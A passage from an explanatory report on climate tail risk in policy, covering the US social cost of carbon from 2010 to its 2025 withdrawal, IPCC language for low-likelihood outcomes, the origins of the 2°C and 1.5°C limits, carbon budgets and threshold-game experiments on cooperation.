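Greenstone and colleagues offer an apparent counterexample, the greenhouse gas and fuel-economy standards for cars of model years 2012 to 2016. They put the cost of the technology at $346 billion through 2050 and the benefits, excluding fuel savings and carbon dioxide reductions, at $278 billion. Valuing the carbon dioxide reductions at the central social cost of carbon adds $177 billion, which turns a net loss of $68 billion into a net gain of $108 billion.

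This depends on leaving out more than $1.5 trillion in fuel savings. Greenstone and colleagues left them out because economists disagree about whether car buyers already take fuel costs into account. Hahn and Ritz also objected to the assumption that the same standards would stay in force until 2050. Even with both choices, the rule breaks even at about 39% of the central value, or roughly $8 for a tonne emitted in 2010, so tail risk was not needed to justify it.

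This evidence omits rules that agencies never proposed, which nobody can observe, and some officials may have been bolder because a higher value was available. Hahn and Ritz thought such an effect unlikely, since laws and court rulings usually determine which rules an agency must write.

### The revisions of 2013 to 2021

In 2013 the working group switched to newer versions of the three models but kept its discount rates, and the values rose by at least half. EPA's *Climate Change*, an archived web page, gives a central value of $46 and a 95th-percentile value of $137 for a tonne emitted in 2020, both in 2011 dollars. The 95th-percentile value was about three times the central one, the same ratio as in 2010. The whole distribution had moved up, with no sign that officials gave the tail more weight. Technical revisions in 2015 and 2016 kept the four values.

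The first Trump administration disbanded the group in 2017 and withdrew its values. For a 2019 rule on power plants, EPA used much lower ones: $8 a tonne at a 3% discount rate and $1 at 7%. EPA had used the same economic models as the group, according to *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office. But it had changed two assumptions. It now counted only damage inside the United States, and it replaced the old discount rates with 3% and 7%.

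Neither change involved a new judgement about how likely catastrophe was, but together they gave catastrophe almost no weight in the estimate. The 2010 group had estimated that the United States would suffer between 7% and 23% of global damage, so leaving out other countries cuts the estimate by a factor of 4 to 14. Discounting at 7% a year shrinks a loss a century away by a factor of almost 870, compared with 19 at 3%.

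President Biden re-established the group in 2021, and it restored the earlier values, adjusted for inflation. A federal court in Louisiana blocked their use, ruling that such an important policy needed clearer authority from Congress. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022, according to the National Law Review. The dispute was about who had the power to set the values, and the treatment of catastrophe had not changed since the Obama years.

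### The increase in 2023

EPA replaced the values in 2023, drawing on 2017 advice from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) reports that the new estimates for a tonne emitted in 2030 ranged from $140 at a 2.5% discount rate to $380 at 1.5%. At the middle rate of 2%, the estimate for a tonne emitted in 2024 was $210. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University calls that figure the best available.

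EPA changed its models, damage estimates and discounting all at once, so the headline increase reveals little about tail risk. Comparing values at the same discount rate gives a better idea:

| Values set in | Tonne emitted in 2030, discounted at 2.5% | Dollars of |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $50 | 2007 |
| 2013 | $80 | 2011 |
| 2021 | $89 | 2020 |
| 2023 | $140 | 2020 |

With the discount rate held at 2.5%, the 2023 estimate was 57% higher than the 2021 one. This lets us roughly separate the effect of the discount rate from that of the new models and methods for a tonne emitted in 2024. In 2020 dollars, the old central value, at a 3% rate, was about $55. Lowering the rate to 2.5% with the old models raises it to about $81. The new models and methods add 57%, which gives about $127. Lowering the rate again, to 2%, brings it to $210.

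The lower discount rate therefore accounts for about $109 of the $155 increase, or 70%. The other $46 comes from all the other changes, including new estimates of damage, climate response and economic growth. Greater weight on catastrophe can account for only part of that $46, unless other changes lowered the estimate.

The decomposition has two weaknesses. First, EPA also changed its discounting method, so a 2.5% rate in 2023 was not quite equivalent to the earlier 2.5%. Second, a lower rate gives more weight to late catastrophes, as it did in the Stern Review. A loss 200 years from now counts for seven times as much at 2% as at 3%. If the models put their worst damage far in the future, some of the $109 comes from catastrophes that the models had always included but the old rate had made negligible.

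The 2010 group considered discount rates as low as 1.4%, the rate Stern used, and found them hard to justify. By 2023, OMB was recommending 2% for long-term effects. The dispute over discounting therefore had a much larger visible effect on the US social cost of carbon than the dispute over tail risk, the reverse of what Weitzman expected.

EPA had also stopped using DICE, PAGE and FUND. Its 2023 values came from three newer sources: the GIVE and DSCIM models, and Howard and Sterner's statistical summary of published damage estimates. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes the use of such values in regulation, tested GIVE under other assumptions. *Calculating the "Social Cost of Carbon" with the GIVE Model* reports that the results are highly sensitive to discounting, the time horizon and climate sensitivity, and concludes that officials can choose assumptions to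 get the answer they want. The decomposition above also shows this sensitivity, but it affects low estimates as much as high ones, as the $1 value of 2019 illustrates.

Even these much higher values may not have changed whether many rules looked worthwhile. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *How Updated Climate Damage Values and Discount Rates Will Affect Regulatory Analysis* reanalyzed three major rules with the new climate values and discount rates. The total for the largest rule rose from $1.6 trillion to $3.1 trillion, but that rule had already looked worthwhile.

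### The withdrawal of the values

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump issued Executive Order 14154. It disbanded the working group again, withdrew its estimates and required EPA to consider eliminating the calculation from all federal permitting and regulation.

On 5 May, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the office within OMB that reviews regulations, sent agencies their instructions in a memorandum, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark 2025). He told them to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly required it, and then to do the minimum. Even where court rulings obliged an agency to estimate the quantity of emissions, it was not to put a dollar value on the harm. Clark expected agencies to need a dollar value in "few to none" of their decisions. If an appeals court did require one, the agency was to ask the Justice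 Department whether it could decline to follow the ruling in other cases.

Clark's main reason was uncertainty, and he listed eight sources of it, including future economic growth, technological progress, the discount rate and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. He thought that presenting such uncertain dollar figures beside firmer costs and benefits would mislead the public.

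Economists on all sides had acknowledged several of these uncertainties for years. Weitzman thought that not knowing how bad the damage could be was a reason to spend more on preventing it. Clark took similar ignorance as a reason to leave the damage out, which in a cost-benefit analysis has the same effect as valuing it at zero. Britain had replaced its uncertain damage estimates with values based on its targets, but the American government dropped its estimates without replacing them.

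EPA applied the new policy when it proposed to repeal the Biden administration's carbon limits for power plants. E&E News' *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* reports that the agency put no dollar value on the resulting climate damage and focused on the savings from removing the limits. EPA would now judge the hypothetical $400 million rule on its costs alone.

EPA has since also repealed the endangerment finding, its 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. Hahn and Ritz's sample included three rules explicitly motivated by climate change, and all three set such limits, so the repeal removes the kind of rule in which a carbon value had the clearest role.

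The executive order and the memorandum bind only federal agencies, but state governments have used the federal estimates in their own rulemaking. In an early case, the first set of estimates came up in a Colorado hearing about an electricity company's plan to retire 900 megawatts of coal-fired generation. Abroad, a 2011 survey that Hahn and Ritz cite found that the Netherlands, Finland and Italy were among the countries using a carbon value that counts worldwide damage.

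## How does the IPCC treat unlikely but severe outcomes?

The Stern Review's modellers and the US working group both relied on the IPCC for some of their assumptions about extreme warming, so how the IPCC describes unlikely outcomes affects calculations outside its own reports.

The IPCC assesses published climate research every five to seven years but does no research itself. Volunteer scientists do the assessment in three working groups, which cover the physical climate, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Each group writes a long report and a short summary for policymakers, and the panel's 195 member governments approve the summary line by line.

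### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors express uncertainty on two scales, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability: "virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "extremely unlikely" at most 5%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Under rules from 2010, authors first judge the evidence and agreement, then assign a level of confidence if they know enough, and give a probability only if they can quantify the uncertainty.

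*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) points out that the likelihood and confidence scales are easy to confuse. If an outcome is likely, its opposite is unlikely. But low confidence that an ice sheet will collapse this century means that the science is weak and could change, and doesn't imply high confidence that the ice sheet will survive.

These rules are sensible, but they put severe outcomes at a disadvantage. Nobody has observed a large ice sheet collapse, so the evidence is limited and model results differ. The authors then can't give a probability, so they leave the outcome out of the numerical range that most readers remember. The search for consensus makes this worse, because authors who disagree about a number can often agree on a qualitative statement.

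This happened with the 2007 estimate of climate sensitivity. If exactly 66% of the probability lies in the IPCC's likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C and the rest is split evenly, there is a 17% chance of a higher value. Martin Manning, who helped lead the physical science group, drew a chart for the authors in which he labelled the area above 4.5°C both "17%" and "Cannot be excluded". Some authors thought such values very unlikely, while others argued that nobody could determine the upper end. The published report uses "cannot be excluded".

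Robert Socolow of Princeton University learned of the chart in 2010, when he was helping to write a report for the US National Research Council and wanted a probability to cite. He thought 17%, the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette, would get a policymaker's attention, whereas "cannot be excluded" suggested a danger that no one took seriously. He examined eleven published probability distributions for climate sensitivity. Four put the chance of exceeding 4.5°C at 22% to 28%, five put it at 3% to 9%, and the other two put it at 14% and 48%. The average is close to 17%, but most of the estimates were clustered on either side of it.

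In 2011 Socolow urged the IPCC to describe high-consequence outcomes vividly and to report disagreements among its authors. They could write, for example, that some of them put the chance at 17% and others at 5%, and explain why. This would have given officials more information than the average or the phrase that replaced it.

### The sea-level range of 2007

In the same assessment, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. According to the table's heading, this range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", the possibility that glaciers would slide into the ocean much faster than before. The IPCC (2007) explained that models of the key processes did not yet exist.

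Elsewhere in the assessment, the IPCC estimated that if the recent acceleration of the ice grew in proportion to warming, it would add 10 to 20 cm to the top of the main range, raising it to about 70 to 80 cm. The IPCC left this increase out of the range because it could not assess how likely it was. It also warned that it could not exclude larger values or provide an upper bound for sea-level rise. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* quotes this caveat beside its version of the graph.

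Some newspapers reported that the IPCC had cut its upper projection of sea level rise from 88 cm in 2001 to 59 cm. RealClimate (2007), a blog written by climate scientists, called these reports incorrect and explained that the 59 cm figure excluded rapid changes in ice flow. The IPCC had stated this exclusion openly, but it had left out the process most able to cause a disaster, and the headlines used the 59 cm figure.

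### From reasons for concern to storylines

The IPCC already had a way to present severe outcomes without giving them probabilities. In 2001 it had grouped climate risks into five "reasons for concern", one of which covered large-scale singular events such as the collapse of an ice sheet. It drew each reason as a vertical bar whose colours run from cool to hot as warming increases. These "burning embers" diagrams show roughly how much warming makes each kind of risk serious.

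The IPCC also avoided putting a price on the damage. In its 1995 assessment, it had tried to compare the costs and benefits of climate action in dollars, but its economists argued over discount rates and how to value lives in rich and poor countries. Governments and authors concluded that an objective global cost-benefit assessment was not feasible for the time being. By the time Weitzman published his theorem about cost-benefit analysis, the IPCC had already abandoned that kind of calculation, so his argument had no obvious place in its reports except as another reason for caution.

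Over the next decade the IPCC came to accept weaker evidence about severe outcomes. A 2012 special report on disasters stressed that even low-confidence information about extremes was worth giving. The Fifth Assessment, completed in 2014, contained far more low-confidence statements than the Fourth.

*The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) advised the report's authors to define risk as "the potential for adverse consequences". This is broader than the usual definition, probability multiplied by harm, because it doesn't require anyone to quantify either. But Reisinger and colleagues did not want authors to call every conceivable harm a risk. They noted that leaving the house can always end badly, but people would normally call it a risk only in circumstances such as a pandemic. Authors who couldn't give a probability were to find another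 way to help officials decide whether to take the danger seriously.

The Sixth Assessment, whose first part appeared in 2021, made "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" an explicit category. These are outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known" but which could do great harm to society and ecosystems. The IPCC described some of them through storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how events might unfold, without assigned probabilities.

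The IPCC's most developed storyline concerns the ice sheets. Floating ice shelves around Antarctica hold back the glaciers behind them. In the storyline, the shelves break up earlier than projected, and the glaciers speed up. Where the bedrock slopes down inland, a retreating glacier exposes thicker ice, which flows out faster still, and tall ice cliffs may collapse under their own weight. Greenland also loses ice faster than projected.

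The IPCC printed the results beside its ordinary projections, which include only processes that scientists understand reasonably well. ICCI's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report* gives the ordinary ranges, and RealClimate (2021) quotes the high-end case:

| Emissions and ice processes | Rise by 2100 | Rise by 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low emissions, ordinary projection | 0.28–0.55 m | 0.37–0.86 m |
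| Very high emissions, ordinary projection | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.98–1.88 m |
| Very high emissions, high-end storyline | Approaching 2 m | 5 m |

The IPCC wrote that it could not rule out the last row because of "deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes". Its 2007 wording was similar, but this time it gave numbers. A city engineer can use them to plan for 2 m of sea level rise, which was impossible when the IPCC had only noted that some processes were missing.

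### How the tail itself moved

While the IPCC was finding better ways to describe extreme outcomes, the evidence about them changed. Very high values of climate sensitivity came to look less likely. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), by Steven Sherwood and colleagues, combined studies of individual feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century and climates of the distant past. The Sixth Assessment drew on similar evidence and gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.

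Combining several kinds of evidence can make a very high climate sensitivity look much less likely. If three independent kinds of evidence each fit a sensitivity of 3°C three times as well as they fit 6°C, together they favour 3°C by 27 to 1. If all three share a hidden error, the true odds are much weaker, which is one reason to be less sure of the upper bound than the calculation suggests.

The upper bound also depends heavily on the estimated strength of feedbacks. In the feedback formula given earlier, a sensitivity of 5°C corresponds to a combined feedback strength of 0.76, and Weitzman's 7°C to 0.83, so a fairly small change in what scientists believed about feedbacks moved the upper end of the range from one to the other.

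The narrower range for climate sensitivity doesn't account for other sources of extreme harm, such as carbon that a warmer planet might release from soils and forests, or the rapid breakup of ice sheets. Meanwhile, the top of the ordinary range for sea-level rise increased from 59 cm in 2007 to 1.01 m in 2021, even though the later figure is the top of only a "likely" range and the earlier one is the top of a 90% range. Someone making the tail argument today would have a stronger case starting with ice sheets than with 10°C of warming.

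Emissions are the other source of extreme warming, and scientists have disagreed about whether to keep the worst-case emissions scenario. For years, the highest scenario researchers used was RCP8.5, and later its successor, SSP5-8.5. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that calling this path "business as usual" was misleading, because it required coal use to increase roughly fivefold by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, that the scenario matched total emissions so far and remained useful for planning up to mid-century.

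Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate models, sided with the critics. They judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 had become implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends. Their new highest scenario has lower emissions.

Since its 2000 special report on emissions, the IPCC has generally refused to assign probabilities to scenarios, on the grounds that nobody can estimate the odds of political and technological change. This probably helped lead people to mistake RCP8.5 for a forecast, because the reports gave no indication of how unlikely it was. Calling RCP8.5 implausible now is a rough but reasonable judgement of probability.

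Modellers are now dropping the very high emissions scenario, but that doesn't remove the danger of extreme warming. At 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, two and a half times the pre-industrial level, the planet would eventually warm by about 4.0°C if climate sensitivity is 3°C and by 6.6°C if it is 5°C. At 1,120 parts per million, it would warm by 6°C with a sensitivity of 3°C. High sensitivity could therefore cause as much warming as very high emissions. The sea-level storyline does need revising, because the IPCC calculated its 2 m and 5 m figures for the scenario being dropped.

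### Does the IPCC understate danger?

The best-known academic version of the charge is *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse and colleagues. They argued that scientists value restraint and fear being called alarmist, so their estimates tend to be too cautious, and that the IPCC had underpredicted at least some important effects of warming. One of their examples, the 2007 sea-level range, is good evidence of underprediction. Their explanation is harder to test, because an estimate can turn out too low from either caution or the lack of a model.

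In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Florian Jehn and colleagues counted how often IPCC reports mentioned different levels of warming and compared the counts with how probable each level was. Relative to its probability, warming of 1.5°C or 2°C was mentioned too often, and warming of 3°C or more far too rarely. A second study the following year found that the IPCC's focus had shifted towards lower temperatures over time. Luke Kemp, who worked on the first study, later led the "Climate Endgame" article on catastrophic scenarios.

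These counts are good evidence of neglect, but not of biased estimates. Governments had adopted 2°C and 1.5°C as limits and commissioned a special report on 1.5°C, so researchers had an ordinary reason to study those temperatures. A report that rarely discusses 4°C could still estimate its probability and effects correctly.

The Australian writers David Spratt and Ian Dunlop went much further in *What Lies Beneath*, a pamphlet published by the Breakthrough National Centre for Climate Restoration. They accused the IPCC of understating a threat to civilisation by concentrating on middle-of-the-range outcomes. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a leading German climate scientist, wrote the foreword. In 2019 Spratt and Dunlop published a scenario for 2050, which some news outlets presented as a prediction that civilisation would probably end. Climate scientists who assessed that claim for the fact-checking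 site Climate Feedback called it speculative and unsupported by evidence.

The record on temperature also counts against a general bias toward understatement. In a 2020 study, Hausfather and colleagues tested 17 past climate projections, including those in the first four IPCC assessments. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for inaccurate assumptions about greenhouse gases and other influences on temperature. In the Sixth Assessment, the IPCC gave less weight to several new models that projected more warming than other evidence supported. Averaging them in with the rest would have been a mistake because they fit the past badly, though campaigners could see the lower weight as more understatement.

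The charge seems right about ice in 2007 and about the attention given to high warming, but mostly wrong about average temperature. This is roughly what we would expect if the rules about evidence are the problem, because temperature projections rest on well-tested models, while IPCC authors can't agree on a probability for outcomes like the collapse of an ice sheet.

### Plans for the Seventh Assessment

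In November 2025 the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research, held an invitation-only workshop in Paris on extreme outcomes. The proceedings, WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), record the participants' views and are not IPCC policy. But many of the participants are writing the IPCC's next assessment.

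They wanted to drop the term "low-likelihood" because they agreed that it gives readers the false impression that the IPCC has assessed the probability and found it low, when usually no one knows what it is. They proposed replacing it with "High Impact Potential" events, whose "probability is not well known" but whose effects would be severe over large areas. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had already objected to the old label. Its *Climate Tipping Points* argues that if warming overshoots 1.5°C, it is no longer appropriate to treat the risk of crossing tipping points as low-probability.

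The new term is more accurate for ice sheets, but its definition, if read strictly, leaves out outcomes that scientists have good reason to think improbable, such as a climate sensitivity above 5°C. The old definition included them, and a 5% chance of very high warming is the kind of risk that people insure against.

Several countries had asked the IPCC for a special report on tipping points. The IPCC gave them a chapter instead, the first on the subject in any of its assessments. The workshop recommended using storylines in the chapter and comparing the world with and without a given collapse, such as that of the Amazon rainforest or the Atlantic currents that carry heat north. Socolow had suggested something similar in 2011, when he imagined a museum display of two worlds with the same greenhouse gas levels, one lucky and one unlucky.

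According to the WCRP and IPCC, current Earth system models do not represent ice sheets and their interaction with ocean circulation, and they omit abrupt permafrost thaw or treat it crudely. Participants in a session on communication said one of the "big unanswered questions" was how to reply when someone asks how likely these events are or when they might happen. They advised scientists to start from what people already experience and to avoid abstract doomsday scenarios.

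It is unclear when governments will receive any of this. Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning* reports that, after more than three years of disagreement over the Seventh Assessment's timetable, governments met in Addis Ababa in October 2026 and suspended the meeting without settling it. Caroline O'Doherty writes in The Irish Times' *Mary Robinson warns countries at Cop31 against undermining IPCC scientists* (2026) that the panel is short of money and that oil-producing states oppose delivering the assessment in 2028 because they expect to dislike the findings.

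### Do governments use it?

People who build near water are the most likely to use estimates of unlikely outcomes. Suppose a barrier protects a city until the sea has risen by 1 m. With very high emissions, the top of the ordinary projection's range reaches 1 m around 2100, and the high-end storyline reaches it decades earlier. Even without knowing the odds, planners can see that they should build foundations strong enough for a taller barrier and decide in advance which signs of melting would make them start raising it.

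The Dutch government plans this way for flooding and water supply, and flood managers in New Zealand used the same method for a long-term river plan. In the United States, the Bureau of Reclamation worked with seven states to find strategies for the Colorado River that would work across many possible futures. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* cites these as successes, though most of the people who wrote it had also worked on IPCC reports.

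The published accounts of all three cases date from 2019, two years before the IPCC adopted its category of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, so the category can't have caused the cases. Projects like these may well have influenced the IPCC instead, since the Sixth Assessment used them as examples and arranged its sea-level projections to suit their planners.

There is much less evidence of use in decisions about emissions. Participants in the Paris workshop questioned whether even the burning embers diagram, the IPCC's best-known picture of severe risk, had influenced policy. Officials there did use the language of catastrophe. James Palmer of New Zealand's environment ministry, which helped pay for the workshop, called tipping points looming realities with an existential dimension. He also complained that governments were still not ambitious enough and doubted that policymakers understood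 how far civilisation depends on a stable climate.

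## Why did governments settle on limits of 2°C and 1.5°C?

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but they did not define how much warming was dangerous. They later agreed on a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial levels, then added a stricter limit of 1.5°C. The IPCC recommended neither limit. In *2°C* (2011), Cointe, Ravon and Guérin found no clear origin for the first limit and no explicit advice from scientists to adopt it.

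### How 2°C became a limit

Nordhaus, who later disputed the dismal theorem, seems to have been the first to suggest 2°C. In papers from 1975 and 1977, he proposed keeping the climate within its normal long-term range. He thought warming of more than 2°C or 3°C would take it outside the range observed over several hundred thousand years. This was a rough rule based on natural variation, and he did not claim that exceeding it would be disastrous. Jaeger and Jaeger (2010), who trace the limit to these papers in *Three views of two degrees*, note that Nordhaus cited no data, called his way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory" and had forgotten the suggestion by 2010.

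The risk of catastrophe became a reason for a 2°C limit in 1990. The climate scientist James Hansen had warned Congress about warming in 1988 but hadn't defined a dangerous level. According to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees*, a team from the Stockholm Environment Institute set out to find one. The team called 2°C an upper limit, beyond which they expected the risks of "grave damage to ecosystems, and of nonlinear responses" to increase rapidly.

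In 1995 the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises the German government, gave an ecological reason for a 2°C limit. It estimated that the global average temperature had peaked at 16.1°C during the past 800,000 years or so, and expected ecosystems to change dramatically above that. It allowed a further 0.5°C, which set the ceiling at 16.6°C. That was 1.3°C above the temperature at the time, and the planet had already warmed by 0.7°C, so the "tolerable window" ended at 2°C above pre-industrial levels. The extra 0.5°C was a judgement, and allowing 1°C instead would have put the limit at 2.5°C.

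This reasoning came from Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who later chaired the council. Jaeger and Jaeger think his importance was mainly political, because he convinced Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister.

The EU Council adopted 2°C in 1996, citing the "serious risk" of greater warming and especially its speed, so its reasons were partly about catastrophe and partly about ecology. Climática's *1.5 and 2°C* reports that the ministers also wanted to keep carbon dioxide below 550 parts per million. The two goals are compatible only if climate sensitivity is about 2°C, so the ministers made no allowance for a high sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 3°C, 550 parts per million would eventually cause about 2.9°C of warming, and at 4.5°C, about 4.4°C.

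Governments settled on 2°C at the 2009 Copenhagen summit mainly as a result of bargaining. Negotiators had spent years discussing a set of linked targets, including one for greenhouse gas concentrations. Cointe and colleagues conclude that they could agree only on 2°C, which was the easiest to understand but also the vaguest and least binding. A temperature limit doesn't determine how much any country has to cut its emissions. The leaders who drafted the Copenhagen Accord attributed the limit to "the scientific view", although scientists mostly regarded it as a political choice. The full conference took note of the accord without adopting it. A year later in Cancún, governments formally adopted 2°C and agreed to review whether it was strict enough.

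### How 1.5°C was added

The review was partly a concession to countries that thought 2°C was too high. At Copenhagen, Tuvalu, other small islands and several African countries had called for 1.5°C, without support from China or India. Climate Home News' *A brief history of the 1.5C target* cites an account in which Chinese delegates wanted the number removed from the text. Mohamed Nasheed, president of the Maldives, replied, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" More than 100 countries backed the slogan "1.5 to Stay Alive", according to Common Dreams (2015).

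These countries thought ruinous losses were likely at a level of warming that richer countries were prepared to accept, so their warnings of catastrophe differed from the tail argument, which is about unlikely outcomes. Their case was mainly about fairness, since average losses that are tolerable for the world can include the destruction of a few countries that emitted very little.

The review brought more than 70 experts together with government negotiators between June 2013 and February 2015. Its two co-facilitators summarised the discussions in UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015). They concluded that the idea of 2°C as a "guardrail", with full protection from harm below it, "no longer works", because warming of 0.85°C was already doing significant harm. They added that deciding which harm is acceptable requires a value judgement. They preferred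 to call the limit a "defence line" or "buffer zone", according to EcoEquity's *The 2C warming limit* (2015). They acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was less robust, but IISD, which reports on UN negotiations, notes that they still recommended pushing the line as low as possible.

Climate Action Network's *Remember the Science* (2015) accuses Saudi Arabia and others of blocking an agreement in June 2015 to send these conclusions to the negotiators drafting the Paris Agreement. In a compromise that December, governments agreed to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue "efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. Pielke quotes this wording in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, then asks why anyone chose 2°C rather than 2.5°C or 3°C.

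In Paris, governments also asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C, which it published in 2018. The report found that coral reefs would decline by a further 70% to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C, and that warming of around 1.5°C to 2°C could trigger instability in the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. It provided strong evidence of ecological harm and some evidence of catastrophe, but governments had already agreed on the limits. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) concludes that 1.5°C originated in the negotiations and that the IPCC endorsed it afterwards.

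### A limit or an optimum

Cost-benefit analysis finds the level of warming at which preventing a little more would cost as much as the damage avoided. In 2008, Nordhaus calculated an optimum of about 3.5°C, reached around 2200. When governments set a limit, they instead decide what they won't accept and then look for the cheapest way to avoid it.

A small change in the estimated costs or damages could also move the economically optimal level of warming a long way. In Jaeger and Jaeger's reading of Nordhaus's results, preventing half a degree of warming anywhere between 3°C and 4°C costs about $1 trillion and avoids about $1 trillion of damage.

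In 2005, EU ministers defended the 2°C limit by claiming that its benefits outweighed its costs. Jaeger and Jaeger show that, without discounting, the ministers' own figures would have justified a limit of 1°C or even 0.5°C. The ministers had already adopted 2°C in 1996, so this calculation cannot have been the reason for it.

### The chance of exceeding the limit

To turn a temperature limit into a limit on emissions, scientists use a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can emit while keeping a given chance of staying below the limit. This works because warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave these budgets, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020:

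| Chance of staying below the limit | 2°C | 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,350 | 500 |
| 67% | 1,150 | 400 |
| 83% | 900 | 300 |

The 67% budget is a common choice for 2°C. A government that adopts it accepts a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2°C even if the whole world stays within it. Halving that risk to 17% would mean cutting the budget by 250 billion tonnes, about six years of emissions at the current rate of roughly 40 billion tonnes a year.

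A carbon budget takes some account of uncertainty. Experts in the 2013–15 review repeatedly pointed out that managing risk under greater uncertainty requires a smaller budget. But a budget set to give a 67% chance of staying within the limit does not depend on how bad the remaining outcomes are, and neither does the 95th percentile in the US carbon values. The British committee's 4°C test at least addressed extreme warming directly.

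The IPCC estimated that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. If this uncertainty follows a bell curve, using the whole 67% budget leaves roughly a 5% chance of exceeding 2.3°C. This is far less alarming than Weitzman's 10°C, because a budget requires emissions to stop. But a bell curve has thin tails, an assumption Weitzman objected to.

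### Can a threshold make countries cooperate?

Diplomats had another reason to want a clear limit. Each country gains by leaving emission cuts to others, but if all of them knew exactly where disaster began, none could risk letting the group fail. The economist Scott Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that under such conditions "nature herself enforces an agreement".

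Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea on 400 students in Germany, who played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, representing cheap and expensive emission cuts. Each chip a player bought earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

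A fair share of 15 chips cost €6. If the others had bought 135, the last player could spend €6 to avoid losing €15, so buying less than a fair share would leave that player worse off. But in some games, players knew only that a random draw would set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, or the loss between €10 and €20.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
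|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

The groups failed because players had too little incentive to buy chips. Within the range of 100 to 200, each additional chip cut the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. The ordinary payment added €0.05, so a €1 chip was worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer. When the threshold was uncertain but the loss was known, players pledged almost 16 chips each on average but bought fewer than eight.

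A narrower range for the threshold makes each chip more valuable. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, one chip reduces the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer. If it lies between 140 and 160, a chip is worth only €0.80. The theory predicts that cooperation will collapse once the range is wider than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested five ranges with 500 students. With the 145–155 range, four of ten groups were certain to avoid the loss and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With the three wider ranges, every group suffered the loss.

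These experiments are good evidence about incentives but much weaker evidence about treaties. The players all had the same wealth, faced the same loss and decided only once, whereas governments differ in wealth and vulnerability, negotiate for decades and answer to voters and industries at home. Countries at Copenhagen pledged too little to meet their own goal, as the players did, but ordinary free-riding would produce the same result even without a threshold.

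The games also didn't test the tail argument, because players never had to decide whether to pay for protection against something that would probably never happen. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference, but even the smallest possible loss, €10, was greater than the €6 cost of a fair share.

Uncertainty about the threshold seems to reduce contributions less when people play repeatedly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 contributed $119 on average. Those who knew only that it was between $0 and $240 contributed $101, a drop of 15%, whereas contributions fell by about half in the one-round game. Some groups were warned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132,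 and they contributed $124. Seven of these ten groups reached $120, compared with three of ten that got no warning, though with so few groups the difference could be due to chance.

Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so talk of dangerous limits may have helped the climate negotiations somewhat. But scientists are unlikely ever to locate a climate threshold as precisely as the successful groups needed. Capability thresholds for AI present the same difficulty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding penalties that don't depend on nature, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

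### The cliff edge and the focal point

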